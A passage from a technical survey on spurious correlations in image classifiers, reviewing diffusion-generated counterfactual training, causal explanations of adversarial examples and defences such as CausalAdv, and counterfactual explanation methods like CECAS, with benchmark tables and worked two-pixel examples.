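Chang and colleagues avoid the problem of separating the factors by using human annotations, such as boxes around the objects. They train on both kinds of edit described earlier, replacing the surroundings and removing the object and filling the hole. A pasture with the cow removed has no label of its own, so for these images they use the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the original class. The loss grows as the classifier becomes more confident that the picture still contains a cow.

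Their clearest result is on Waterbirds, for birds on the "wrong" background, such as a waterbird on land. Accuracy on these pictures rose from 76.1% to 89.6% with both kinds of edit, and to 90.6% with an added penalty for using pixels outside the box. Accuracy on birds with the usual background fell from 98.4% to 94.8%. The quality of the filling also matters, since accuracy on the wrong background fell to 71.7% when Chang and colleagues filled the hole with shuffled pixels and used only those edits.

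The gain was much smaller on camera-trap photographs, which have naturally varied backgrounds. At new locations, the AUC rose from 70.2% to at most 72.3% with the edits alone and to 72.2% with the penalty alone. Combining the penalty with edits that removed the animal gave the best result, 74.0%.

Chang and colleagues also measured how the background affected individual predictions. On ImageNet-9, they compared original pictures with versions whose background came from a different class, and recorded how much the probability of that class rose. The average rise was 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training and 6.8 after training with both kinds of edit and the penalty. The classifier depended less on the background after the second kind of training but was still far from ignoring it.

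Accuracy alone would have given a different impression, because replacing the surroundings with shuffled pixels raised it on all four ImageNet-9 test sets, including those where the background agrees with the object. But the average rise only fell to 9.2 points. Chang and colleagues suspect that the extra pictures of each object helped the classifier recognise objects in general.

Heat maps that show which pixels a classifier uses can also mislead. On Waterbirds, the strongest penalty that Chang and colleagues report made the heat maps match the birds best but lowered accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background to 72.4%. This result weakens another argument by Mao and colleagues, who present heat maps centred on the object as evidence that their classifier is right for the right reasons.

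### Diffusion models and simpler remedies

Diffusion models produce more convincing edits than the generators of 2021 and 2022, but training on their edits has to be compared with methods that need much less computation. *Group balancing* gives rare combinations of label and spurious factor more influence, for instance by showing them more often. *Last-layer retraining* refits only the final layer of a trained network on a balanced set of images. This can work if the network has already learned to detect the object but gives the background too much weight.

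Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, change the object and keep the background. They first choose the training pictures with the lowest loss, which mostly show the usual combinations of object and background. A segmentation model finds the object, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion replaces it with an object of the other class. For example, a waterbird on a lake becomes a landbird on a lake, and the label changes to match. They then use the original classifier's response to discard edits that look unsuccessful, and retrain the classifier on the real and generated pictures.

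They compare their worst-group accuracy with results from earlier papers. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog images in which the surrounding objects, such as sofas or bicycles, correlate with the animal.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| Retraining with more weight on earlier errors | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
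| Recombining parts of existing pictures | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Diffusion edits | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

Training on diffusion-edited images clearly works better than ordinary training, but not always better than simpler methods. It matches last-layer retraining on Waterbirds but scores 2.5 points lower on CelebA. It does best on MetaShift, although recombining existing images achieves most of the improvement there.

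The 93.0% on Waterbirds also comes from the best of five settings. Yazdan Parast and colleagues varied the number of example pictures they used to teach the diffusion model what each class looks like, and the results ranged from 88.9% to 93%, with no steady trend. The method also doesn't save much labelling compared with last-layer retraining, since both use a validation set with group labels, though last-layer retraining also trains on it.

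The automatic check discarded as unusable 299 of the 400 pictures in which the diffusion model was meant to turn a dog into a cat, often because the dog was tiny or missing in the original. Without this check, worst-group accuracy fell to 91.3% on Waterbirds, 81.7% on CelebA and 80.6% on MetaShift.

The Waterbirds accuracy limits how much the classifier can still depend on the background. If the classifier is right at least 93% of the time in every group, at most 7% of its predictions are wrong on each background. By the earlier inequality, changing every bird's background from land to water could change at most 14% of the predictions, assuming that the test backgrounds were assigned at random among birds with the same label. Last-layer retraining, which uses no generated images, gives nearly the same limit.

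*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses image edits that change a classifier's decision while keeping the picture realistic. Training on the edited images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12% over ordinary training. Last-layer retraining gained 18 points in the table above, though the two papers' baselines may differ.

### When there are few exceptions

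Balancing a dataset is difficult when it has hardly any exceptions to the spurious correlation. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, studied this situation with a method that searches for a classifier's mistakes. A diffusion model edits a picture until the classifier changes its prediction. A "teacher", either a person or another program, then decides whether the feature that determines the label has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier.

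Suppose a classifier associates blond hair with women. Editing a picture of a blond woman until the classifier predicts "not blond" may produce a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher labels the picture "blond", and it becomes a new example of the combination that was missing.

Bender and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets. For four of them, they used 1,000 training pictures and set the correlation between label and spurious factor to 0.96, so at most a few dozen pictures go against the correlation. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious factor. "Worst-group training" reduces the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst.

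| Dataset (spurious factor) | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Last-layer retraining | Diffusion edits with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

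The diffusion edits beat both simple remedies on every dataset, and the margins were widest where Bender and colleagues had added the spurious factor themselves. On the tumour pictures, a method that penalises the network for using a known spurious feature did even better, scoring 81.3%. Random diffusion edits that didn't target the classifier's mistakes helped a little on the first two datasets and not at all on the other three, so extra variety can't explain the results.

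The comparison depends heavily on the teacher, though. Bender and colleagues point out that only the competing methods received perfect group labels. But in most of their experiments, the teacher was a network they had trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a network could use it as the classifier. A human teacher, which is more realistic, also improved the classifier, but they tested this only on the grey squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance.

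The choice of generator matters just as much. On the tumour images, classifiers trained on counterfactuals made in three other ways had accuracies of 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, no better than with ordinary training.

The advantage was also smaller for pretrained networks. When Bender and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the tumour pictures, their method scored 6.8 points higher than last-layer retraining. With UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, the advantage was 2.3 points when they adjusted the whole model and 1.6 points when they trained only a final layer on top of it.

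Generated pictures have the clearest advantage when the correlation is perfect. If every cow in the dataset is on grass and every camel on sand, there are no exceptions to show the classifier more often, and last-layer retraining has no balanced set to learn from. Bender and colleagues found that their method still worked in this case on the grey squares and the smiling faces. The missing information came from the teacher, because nothing in such a dataset indicates whether "cow" refers to the animal or the grass.

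## Does the graph explain adversarial examples, and does the defence built on it work?

Zhang and colleagues drew their graph to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a network, and derived a defence from it, CausalAdv. The graph doesn't support their conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they rely on correlations between style and label. The defence raises accuracy under attack by about two percentage points, but its extra loss term may work for reasons unrelated to style.

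### Attacking a network and training it on the attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the network's output worse. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) makes the change in several small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_B\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x^t;\theta),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π_B moves any pixel that has changed by more than the limit ε back to that limit.

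The earlier attack on the half-hidden cow started from pixel values of (0.4, 1.1) and could change each by up to 0.7. With a step size of 0.3, the first two steps give (0.1, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.5). A third would give (−0.5, 0.2), which changes each pixel by 0.9, so the projection moves the values back to (−0.3, 0.4), the same result as the earlier single large step. In a deep network, the gradient changes between steps, so several small steps are usually more effective than the single step of the older *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM).

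*Adversarial training* trains the network on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{E\in B}\ \ell\big(h(X+E;\theta),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and gradient descent then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels. Madry and colleagues proposed this form of training in 2018, and most later defences build on it. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

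### From the graph to an explanation

Zhang and colleagues start from the path that opens between style and label once the image is known, although that path can matter only where the image leaves the content uncertain. They then apply the earlier expansion over styles to attacked images as well:

$$P_\theta(Y\mid X')=\sum_s P_\theta(s\mid X')\,P_\theta(Y\mid X',s)$$

The subscript θ indicates that the attack depends on the network's weights. Either factor could differ from its counterpart for natural images. Zhang and colleagues interpret the first factor as style information, such as texture, and argue that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change it, so the attack must work through the second factor, the association between style and label for a given image. They infer that learning this association makes networks vulnerable.

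The elimination doesn't work, because an imperceptible perturbation leaves the content as untouched as the style. If the content settles the label, we can expand over the content instead:

$$P_\theta(Y\mid X')=\sum_c P_\theta(c\mid X')\,P(Y\mid c)$$

In this expansion, the second factor is the same for natural and attacked images, so any difference must come from the first, which is what can be inferred about the content from the image. The difference therefore appears in the style–label association under one expansion of the same distribution and in the content under the other, so neither expansion can identify its cause.

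A classifier can also be vulnerable without using style. Suppose its weights are (1, 0), so that it ignores the ground. The animal pixel of the half-hidden cow is 0.4, and the classifier correctly predicts "cow". An attack that lowers the pixel by 0.7 brings it to −0.3, and the prediction becomes "camel". The attack works because the causal feature is faint, so removing every spurious correlation from the training data would not help.

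### How the attack puts the label into the image

In the graph, the label helps cause the perturbation, which adds a path from the label to the attacked image, Y → E → X′. Conditioning on X′ also opens the path S → X → E ← Y, because X′ is an effect of the collider E. The association between style and label can therefore change sharply under attack, as Zhang and colleagues claim. But the attack can create the new association even if there was none for the network to learn.

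In the two-pixel camera without noise, for example, the four scenes are equally likely, so the ground is independent of the animal. The classifier has weights (2, 1), and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.7.

| Scene | Natural pixels | Score | Attacked pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | 3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| Cow on sand | (1, −1) | 1 | (0.3, −1.7) | −1.1 |
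| Camel on grass | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−0.3, 1.7) | 1.1 |
| Camel on sand | (−1, −1) | −3 | (−0.3, −0.3) | −0.9 |

A positive score means "cow", so the classifier is right about every natural picture but only half of the attacked ones. In the natural pictures, the second pixel, which shows the ground, carries no information about the animal. The attacker lowers this pixel for every cow and raises it for every camel, so after the attack it identifies the animal perfectly, with 0.3 and −1.7 occurring only for cows.

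The true label is therefore as certain given the attacked pixels as it was given the natural ones, yet the classifier gets it wrong. The error comes from the classifier's weights, and P(Y | X′) describes only the true label, so comparing the label distributions for natural and attacked images cannot explain the error without also considering what the network computes.

Real networks may learn to infer the label from the perturbation. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a network trained on one-step attacks on CIFAR-10. The network correctly classified 85.49% of natural images, 86.32% of images under the one-step attack, and 23.40% under PGD with 20 steps. Attacked images should be harder to classify than natural ones, so the higher accuracy under the one-step attack suggests that the perturbation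 revealed the label. Training may also have made the network's gradient misleading, so that a single step no longer finds a damaging change.

### The CausalAdv loss

CausalAdv is meant to make the association between style and label the same on attacked images as on natural ones. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(X+E),Y\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(X),Y\big)+\lambda\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\mu(X+E)),Y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\mu(X)),Y\big)\Big]$$

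where CE is the cross-entropy loss and E is the perturbation that PGD finds. The network h predicts the label in the usual way. A second classifier, g, predicts it from μ, the estimated style, and λ sets the weight of this added part. Zhang and colleagues fix β at 1.

The style is unlabelled, so CausalAdv constructs it. The last layer of h multiplies the network's representation r by a matrix W_c to get a score for each class. CausalAdv treats these scores as the content and defines the style as μ = W_s r, where W_s spans the directions orthogonal to those in W_c, after allowing for correlations within r. If r is normally distributed, content and style are statistically independent. CausalAdv also adds Gaussian noise to the style. For a linear g, Zhang and colleagues replace the average over this noise with an upper bound, which in effect requires g to separate the classes by a wider margin.

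This construction finds the true style only if the network's output already doesn't depend on it. In the two-pixel example, the classifier has weights (2, 1), and the orthogonal direction is (1, −2). The estimated style is the animal pixel minus twice the ground pixel, which is −1 for a cow on grass, 3 for a cow on sand, −3 for a camel on grass and 1 for a camel on sand. Each scene has its own value, so the estimated "style" is enough to determine the animal. With weights of (1, 0), the orthogonal direction would be (0, 1), which is the ground, but that classifier doesn't need the correction because its output already doesn't depend on the ground.

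The added terms also reward the network for predicting the label from the style. If the style carried no information about the label, natural and attacked images would match perfectly because neither would show the association, but with ten balanced classes each of the two terms would be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A style that predicts the label well brings both terms close to zero. Training therefore pushes the shared representation to carry label information in the "style" directions as well. In practice, CausalAdv adds a second classifier that uses a different part of the representation and must also withstand the attack.

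Without the added part, the loss reduces to earlier methods. Setting λ and γ to zero leaves the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, also sets λ to zero, but it keeps the loss on natural images and replaces the label in the first term with the network's output for the natural image. This soft target trains the network to respond to the attacked image as it does to the original. CausalAdv has two variants, one that adds the style term to Madry and colleagues' method and one that adds it to TRADES.

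### What the style term gained in 2021

Zhang and colleagues tested both variants on CIFAR-10. In the table, "best" is the saved copy of the network with the highest accuracy under attack, and "last" is the network at the end of training. The first three columns are for ResNet-18, and the last column is for a larger network, WRN-34-10, under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks and has become the standard test because it has no settings to tune.

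| Training | Natural (best) | PGD, 20 steps (best) | PGD, 20 steps (last) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 46.38% | 49.58% |
| With style term | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.82% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.80% | 52.46% |
| TRADES with style term | 81.22% | 54.55% | 53.64% | 54.09% |

The style term improves accuracy under attack in every comparison, by more than the results vary between training runs. Adding it to plain adversarial training raises accuracy by 2.5 points under PGD but lowers it by 3.1 points on natural images. TRADES, which does not model style, gains 1.7 points under PGD over the same baseline and loses less accuracy on natural images. Adding the style term to TRADES raises accuracy by 0.9 points under PGD and 1.6 under AutoAttack.

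The 54.44% also depends on choices that the theory doesn't justify. It comes from a version that uses a neural network for g, but the upper bound assumes g is linear. The linear version reached 53.36%. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of λ, and the four they didn't choose gave 53.16% to 53.65%, so a gain of about 1.5 points is more typical.

At the end of training, the accuracy of the network with the style term dropped from 51.82% under 20 steps of PGD to 48.05% under 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack that targeted the style term directly. This check is important because some defences only work against attackers who don't know about them. Accuracy fell to 51.68%, so this defence doesn't depend on the attacker being unaware of it.

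The gain is largest at the end of training, at 5.4 points. Networks tend to overfit during adversarial training, so their accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. The style term reduces this decline, but any effective *regulariser* (an extra term that discourages overfitting) would probably do the same.

The published ablation only adds and removes whole terms of the loss, so it can't show whether the gain comes from a causal effect or from regularisation. (Its CIFAR-100 columns repeat the CIFAR-10 figures, apparently by mistake, since accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 was only 25.15% without the style term and 27.62% with it.) A more informative ablation would keep the second classifier but give it randomly chosen directions of the representation instead of the orthogonal ones. If the gain remained, it would not be due to the estimate of style. Researchers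 could also swap the backgrounds of test images and count how often the prediction changes. The causal account implies fewer changes after training with the style term, while a general regulariser might not affect the count.

As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues sorted test images by how far the attack moved the network's output and found that CausalAdv had its largest advantage on images where the output moved most. But any defence, whatever its mechanism, has the most to gain on those images, because an attack that barely moves the output seldom changes the prediction.

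### Small perturbations and large backgrounds

Resisting small perturbations is different from ignoring the background, but for the camera in the table of four scenes, the same weights do both. With weights of (1, 0), the classifier scores every attacked cow 0.3 and every attacked camel −0.3, and classifies them all correctly. Adversarial training would favour these weights over (2, 1), so the classifier would stop using the ground.

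Adversarial training can also push a network away from a causal feature and towards a spurious one. Suppose the fine texture of the coat always makes certain pixels 2 levels brighter for a cow and 2 levels darker for a camel. Grass and sand change the brightness by 50 levels but match the animal in only 90% of photographs. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can reverse the texture but not the ground. Under attack, a classifier that uses the texture is always wrong, while one that uses the ground is still right 90% of the time, so adversarial training would push the network towards using the ground.

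The evidence on real data is mixed. Earlier work found that adversarial training can make networks less robust to changes in the data distribution, and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies exceptions when the perturbations are smaller. Either way, accuracy under PGD is a poor measure of whether a network has stopped relying on style.

### Noise as an instrument

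Hua and colleagues explain adversarial examples with a different graph, X ← S → Y, in which style is a confounder instead of one of two independent causes of the image. They can't observe the style, so they use an *instrumental variable*, which affects X, is independent of the confounder, and influences Y only through X. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) describes a well-known example from economics. Ability and family background affect both education and earnings, so comparing people with more and less education gives a biased estimate of how much education raises earnings. Living near a college affects how much education people get but presumably doesn't affect their earnings in any other way, so it can serve as an instrument.

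For images, Hua and colleagues use random noise that they add to the features inside the network. Suppose y = 2x + 3s, and an image has x = 5 and s = 1, so y = 13. Noise that raises x by 1 gives y = 15. The difference of 2 is the effect of x alone, because s is the same in both cases and cancels out. Their loss penalises differences between the effects that they estimate from different noise samples. They combine it with an *information bottleneck*, which trains the features Z to keep information about the label and discard other information about the image:

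$$L=-I(Z;Y)+\alpha\,I(Z;X)+\beta\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert$$

where I is mutual information and w_i is the effect estimated from noise sample i.

Hua and colleagues define Y in this graph as the prediction, but style can affect a network's prediction only through the image, so there should be no separate arrow from S to Y. If Y were the true label, noise inside the network could not change it, and the estimated effect would always be zero. In practice, they measure how strongly the network's output responds to noise. Penalising differences in this response makes the network smoother, which could help against small perturbations whatever the right graph is.

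The noise term clearly helps when added to the bottleneck. On handwritten digits under PGD, accuracy was 38.98% with the bottleneck alone and 53.71% with both parts. Accuracy was only 16.88% with the noise term alone, and it fell to 20.49% when the noise term had too much weight.

On CIFAR-10, the method is much less robust than adversarial training. Under PGD with 20 steps, its accuracy was 35.89%, compared with 22.81% for a standard information bottleneck and 33.62% for *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, whose instrument is a set of masks that sample the image around different centres. Adversarial training reached 61.20%. That is surprisingly high for AlexNet, an old and simple network. Zhang and colleagues got only 51.92% with ResNet-18, so the two attacks may have differed in strength. The new method was more accurate on unaltered images, at 91.76% compared with 85.39%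 for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it scored 28.7% with AlexNet and 34.66% with WRN-34-10, while Zhang and colleagues report 49.58% for plain adversarial training on the same type of network as the latter. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that a linear causal model can't fully describe a nonlinear network.

Kim and colleagues do not specify the confounder, and they use the change in a network's features between the natural and the attacked image as their instrument. This is a doubtful instrument because the attack depends on the image and the label, so anything that confounds these two can also affect the instrument. Kim and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. Researchers have built defences on all three graphs, so a defence's success is weak evidence for the graph it is based on.

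### Robust accuracy in 2026

The results of 2021 and 2022 are now far below the best. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. The leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 ranking, with the same limit of 8/255, includes 98 networks published between 2018 and 2024. Their average accuracy under attack is 53.44%, so CausalAdv's 54.09% would now be about average. The best network, a version of WRN-94-16 that uses the MeanSparse method, scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on natural images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, a WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, possibly because it uses an older copy of the leaderboard.

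Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on natural images. The best undefended network reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. On average, the defended networks are 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

Papers on causal defences continue to report small gains over earlier defences. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with "inverse" adversarial examples, which are images changed to make the network more confident in the right class. Some defences train a network to respond to attacked images as it does to these. Luo and colleagues found that inverse examples shift the network's attention towards the background, so they estimate the background's contribution to the output and subtract a share w of it, where w varies from image to image.

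With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.10% to 54.56% and natural accuracy from 83.95% to 85.92%, compared with the group's previous method, which always subtracts the whole contribution. Adding training images had a larger effect. With a bigger network, increasing the number of generated images from 5,000 to 200,000 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.83% to 62.17%.

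Luo and colleagues subtract only a share because backgrounds can be useful. When they removed the background from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell for some classes and rose for others. Their ablation is more informative than CausalAdv's because it changes only how the method sets the weights. Fixed weights gave 52.99%, one weight per class gave 53.73%, and one per image gave 54.56%.

However, the score behind these weights doesn't measure whether a background helps. To compute it, Luo and colleagues take a separate classifier's confidence in the right class for the whole picture, p, and for a copy with noise in place of the object, p′. The score is

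$$b=\frac{[p-p']_+-[p'-p]_+}{[p-p']_++[p'-p]_++\xi},\qquad w=\frac{1-b}{2}$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and ξ is a small constant. Only one of the two differences can be positive, so b is close to 1 whenever the object raises the confidence. If a cow on grass has p = 0.95 and p′ = 0.80, and a cow on sand has p = 0.60 and p′ = 0.05, both get a score near 1. The method then treats both backgrounds as helpful and subtracts almost nothing, even though the sand is misleading. During training, a small network predicts the score from the image, and its predictions vary more gradually, but it learned them from this same formula. The higher accuracy with individual weights is therefore not evidence that the method can tell helpful backgrounds from misleading ones.

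## Should an explanation of a classifier leave spurious factors unchanged?

Developers can also look for shortcuts with counterfactual explanations, which are small, meaningful edits that change a classifier's prediction. Researchers want these edits to be *plausible*, meaning that they show a change that makes sense in the world, such as a cow turning into a camel. This is a reason to keep the spurious factor S fixed. Researchers also want the edits to be *faithful*, meaning that they show what the classifier uses, which requires letting S change. The two aims conflict whenever the classifier relies on S.

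In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues criticize existing methods for making spurious changes to the background. They also use their own edits to detect spurious features that mislead ImageNet classifiers.

### Steering an edit away from the background

Qiao and colleagues choose plausibility, arguing that changing spurious factors seldom gives a meaningful or actionable explanation, even when the classifier relies on them. Their method, CECAS, starts from projected gradient descent with a target label. Each step changes the pixels to lower the loss for "camel" rather than to raise the loss for "cow". Without further constraints, this search would change whichever pixels lower the loss fastest, including those that show the ground.

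To discourage that, CECAS needs an estimate of S. A variational autoencoder takes the classifier's internal representation of the picture and splits it into two parts, C and S. Its training rewards a strong influence of C on the label and an accurate reconstruction of the representation from both parts. (Whether such a split finds the true factors is uncertain, as with any separation of unlabelled factors.) An auxiliary classifier g then learns to predict the label from S alone. The search for the edited image x′ minimises

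$$\ell\big(f(D(x')),\,y'\big)+\alpha\,L_S\big(g(s),\,g(s')\big)$$

where f is the classifier under study, y′ is the target label, and s and s′ are the estimates of S before and after the edit. The penalty L_S grows as the output of g moves away from its original value, and α sets its weight. D is a diffusion model that adds noise to the image and removes it again, which filters out the meaningless fine patterns of an ordinary adversarial attack.

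The penalty acts on abstract features, so individual pixels can still drift. CECAS therefore runs another search with a penalty on the total pixel change, marks the pixels that changed most, and widens the marked region a little. An inpainting step keeps the edit inside this region and restores the original picture elsewhere. (The printed formula for this step swaps the two regions, but the text makes the intention clear.)

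CECAS penalizes changes in the output of g rather than changes in S itself, so a background change that doesn't affect g's output isn't penalized. The penalty also relies on g predicting the label better than chance, which, as noted earlier, requires either a correlation between C and S or content that leaked into the estimate of S. Otherwise, g would give the same output for every image, and the penalty would have no effect.

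### Flip rates and unrelated attributes

Qiao and colleagues compare CECAS with two earlier methods that use diffusion models. DiME steers the diffusion process with the classifier's gradients, while ACE runs an adversarial attack through a diffusion model and then restores parts of the original. The table gives results on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of the CelebA faces. The flip rate is the share of pictures whose prediction changes. "Other attributes" measures how many attributes besides the target changed, so lower is better.

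| Method | Flip rate, smile | Other attributes, smile | Flip rate, age | Other attributes, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 90.00% | 2.52 | 94.55% | 4.00 |
| ACE | 77.50% | 2.76 | 63.45% | 5.73 |
| CECAS | 97.85% | 2.42 | 96.15% | 5.33 |

CECAS flips the most predictions, and its pictures stay much closer to the originals than DiME's. But results are mixed on the measure closest to the paper's causal claim, which is how many other attributes change. DiME changed fewer than CECAS for age, for smiles in the smaller CelebA pictures (1.99 against 2.29) and for gender in CelebA-HQ (7.55 against 8.30). CECAS changed fewer for gender in CelebA (4.53 against 4.91).

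A likely reason for the high flip rate is that the main search in CECAS has no penalty on pixel changes, whereas ACE has one. The penalty on S can't be the reason, because a stronger penalty lowers the flip rate.

On three pairs of ImageNet classes, CECAS also flipped more predictions than ACE. The rates were 93.33% against 76.67% for turning a sorrel horse into a zebra, and 83.33% against 80.00% for turning a Persian cat into an Egyptian cat. All the rates for the three pairs are multiples of one-thirtieth, so they may come from as few as 30 pictures per pair. If so, the two methods differed by only one picture on the cats.

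GPT-4o also scored the edits on whether the change was convincing, whether irrelevant regions stayed the same, and whether the result was realistic and close to the original. CECAS came first on seven of eight datasets. Because GPT-4o saw only the pictures, its scores measure plausibility and can't show whether an edit describes the classifier.

### What happens when the penalty gets stronger

When Qiao and colleagues increased α, the flip rate fell steadily, and so did a measure of how readily the classifier's confidence shifted towards the target. They conclude that many of the flips at low α relied on spurious shortcuts.

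This may well be true, but leaked content would produce the same curve. Take a version of the two-pixel classifier with weights (1, 0), which ignores the ground, and the photograph of the half-hidden cow, whose animal pixel is 0.4. Suppose the autoencoder has mistakenly put the animal pixel into S. If the penalty is the squared change in that pixel, the search minimises

$$\ln(1+e^{a})+\alpha\,(a-0.4)^2$$

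over the new value a. The best value is negative, and so gives "camel", only if α is below 0.625. Clearer cows resist at smaller values of α, so over many photographs the flip rate would fall as α rises, even though this classifier has no shortcut at all. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to look at the flips that disappear and check whether they had changed the background or the object.

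Qiao and colleagues set α separately for each dataset, from 0.005 to 0.5, to balance the flip rate against image quality. If they are right about the shortcuts, some of the remaining flips probably still use them, and the person looking at the explanation doesn't know which ones do.

Leaving spurious factors unchanged can hide a classifier's reliance on them. Qiao and colleagues give an example in which ACE sometimes adds dark patches to young women's chins when making them look old. They trace the patches to the correlation between beards and age among men, and count them as a defect that CECAS avoids. The patches are a defect if the diffusion model added them for no reason, but if the classifier treats a dark chin as a sign of age, its developer needs to see them. Adding only the patch to a young face and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the classifier uses it.

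### A classifier that looks only at the ground

Suppose a two-pixel classifier has weights (0, 1), so it relies only on the ground. The photograph of the half-hidden cow has pixel values (0.4, 1.1) and a score of 1.1, so the classifier labels it "cow". If an explanation has to keep the ground fixed, no change to the animal can alter the score, and the search for a change that alters the label fails.

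A failure to flip the classifier's prediction is informative only if it is reported, and researchers often compute the quality of their edits from the successful flips alone. For example, if a classifier depends on the background in 60 of 100 photographs and on the animal in the other 40, a search that keeps the background fixed produces 40 explanations, all about the animal. A reader who sees only those would think the classifier is sound.

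An explanation that keeps the background fixed can also change the prediction and still mislead. Real photographs have no pixel reserved for the ground, so a network might judge the ground by the average greenness of the whole frame and answer "cow" if it exceeds 0.5. Suppose grass has a greenness of 0.9, a brown coat 0.3 and a black coat 0. In a distant shot where the cow fills 20% of the frame, changing the coat from brown to black lowers the average only from 0.78 to 0.72. In a close-up where the cow fills 45%, the same change lowers it from 0.63 to 0.495, and the prediction becomes "camel" because the classifier uses this average to detect grass. But the edit is small and changes only the animal, so it wrongly suggests that the classifier confuses black cows with camels.

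*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a real network with nearly this fault. The images show a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the label, but the network learned to use the background because it covers more pixels and its brightness correlates with the label. ACE flipped only 3.4% of the network's predictions. DiME flipped 31.9%, but only 28.4% of those flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the first, which suggests that most were adversarial noise. DiME scored 0 and ACE 36.7 on a measure of how often the edits changed the background, where about 100 is correct.

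But neither method deliberately holds the background fixed, so these failures have another cause. Bender and colleagues propose the smooth counterfactual explorer, which follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier. It flipped every prediction and scored 103.9 for changing the background. Without the smoothing, it flipped only 2.0% of predictions. The other searches had apparently got stuck where the gradient gave no useful direction. A search can therefore fail to flip a prediction because of the constraint on S or because the search itself is weak, and rerunning the same search without the constraint would show which.

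Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality picture that reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly warns that the generative models researchers add to make edits plausible often lead to explanations that don't match the classifier's logic. For instance, an external encoder can introduce biases that the classifier doesn't share.

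A faithful explanation can also be implausible. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) reports edits for a model of housing data that are highly implausible, apparently because they reflect what the model has learned. The paper also finds that an explanation can often be both faithful and nearly as plausible as the best alternatives. This makes sense if the model is good, since a faithful edit for a classifier that uses only the animal changes the animal.

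### One edit is not enough

Letting S change doesn't guarantee that the search will reveal a shortcut. For the classifier with weights (2, 1), the smallest total change that flips the prediction for the half-hidden cow affects only the animal pixel. Putting the same cow on sand also flips the prediction, but the search doesn't return this change because it is larger.

Bender and colleagues deal with this by locking whatever an earlier edit has changed, so the next edit has to change something else. In the example, locking the animal pixel would force the search to lower the ground pixel by just over 1.9. On a classifier for blond hair, their method produced one edit that darkened the hair and another that exposed a shortcut by changing features associated with gender.

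Mixed evidence of this kind seems common. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) finds that the models it evaluates favour relevant concepts overall, but that many of its explanations combine them with spurious ones, such as the water in pictures of ships.

### Changing a suspected factor on purpose

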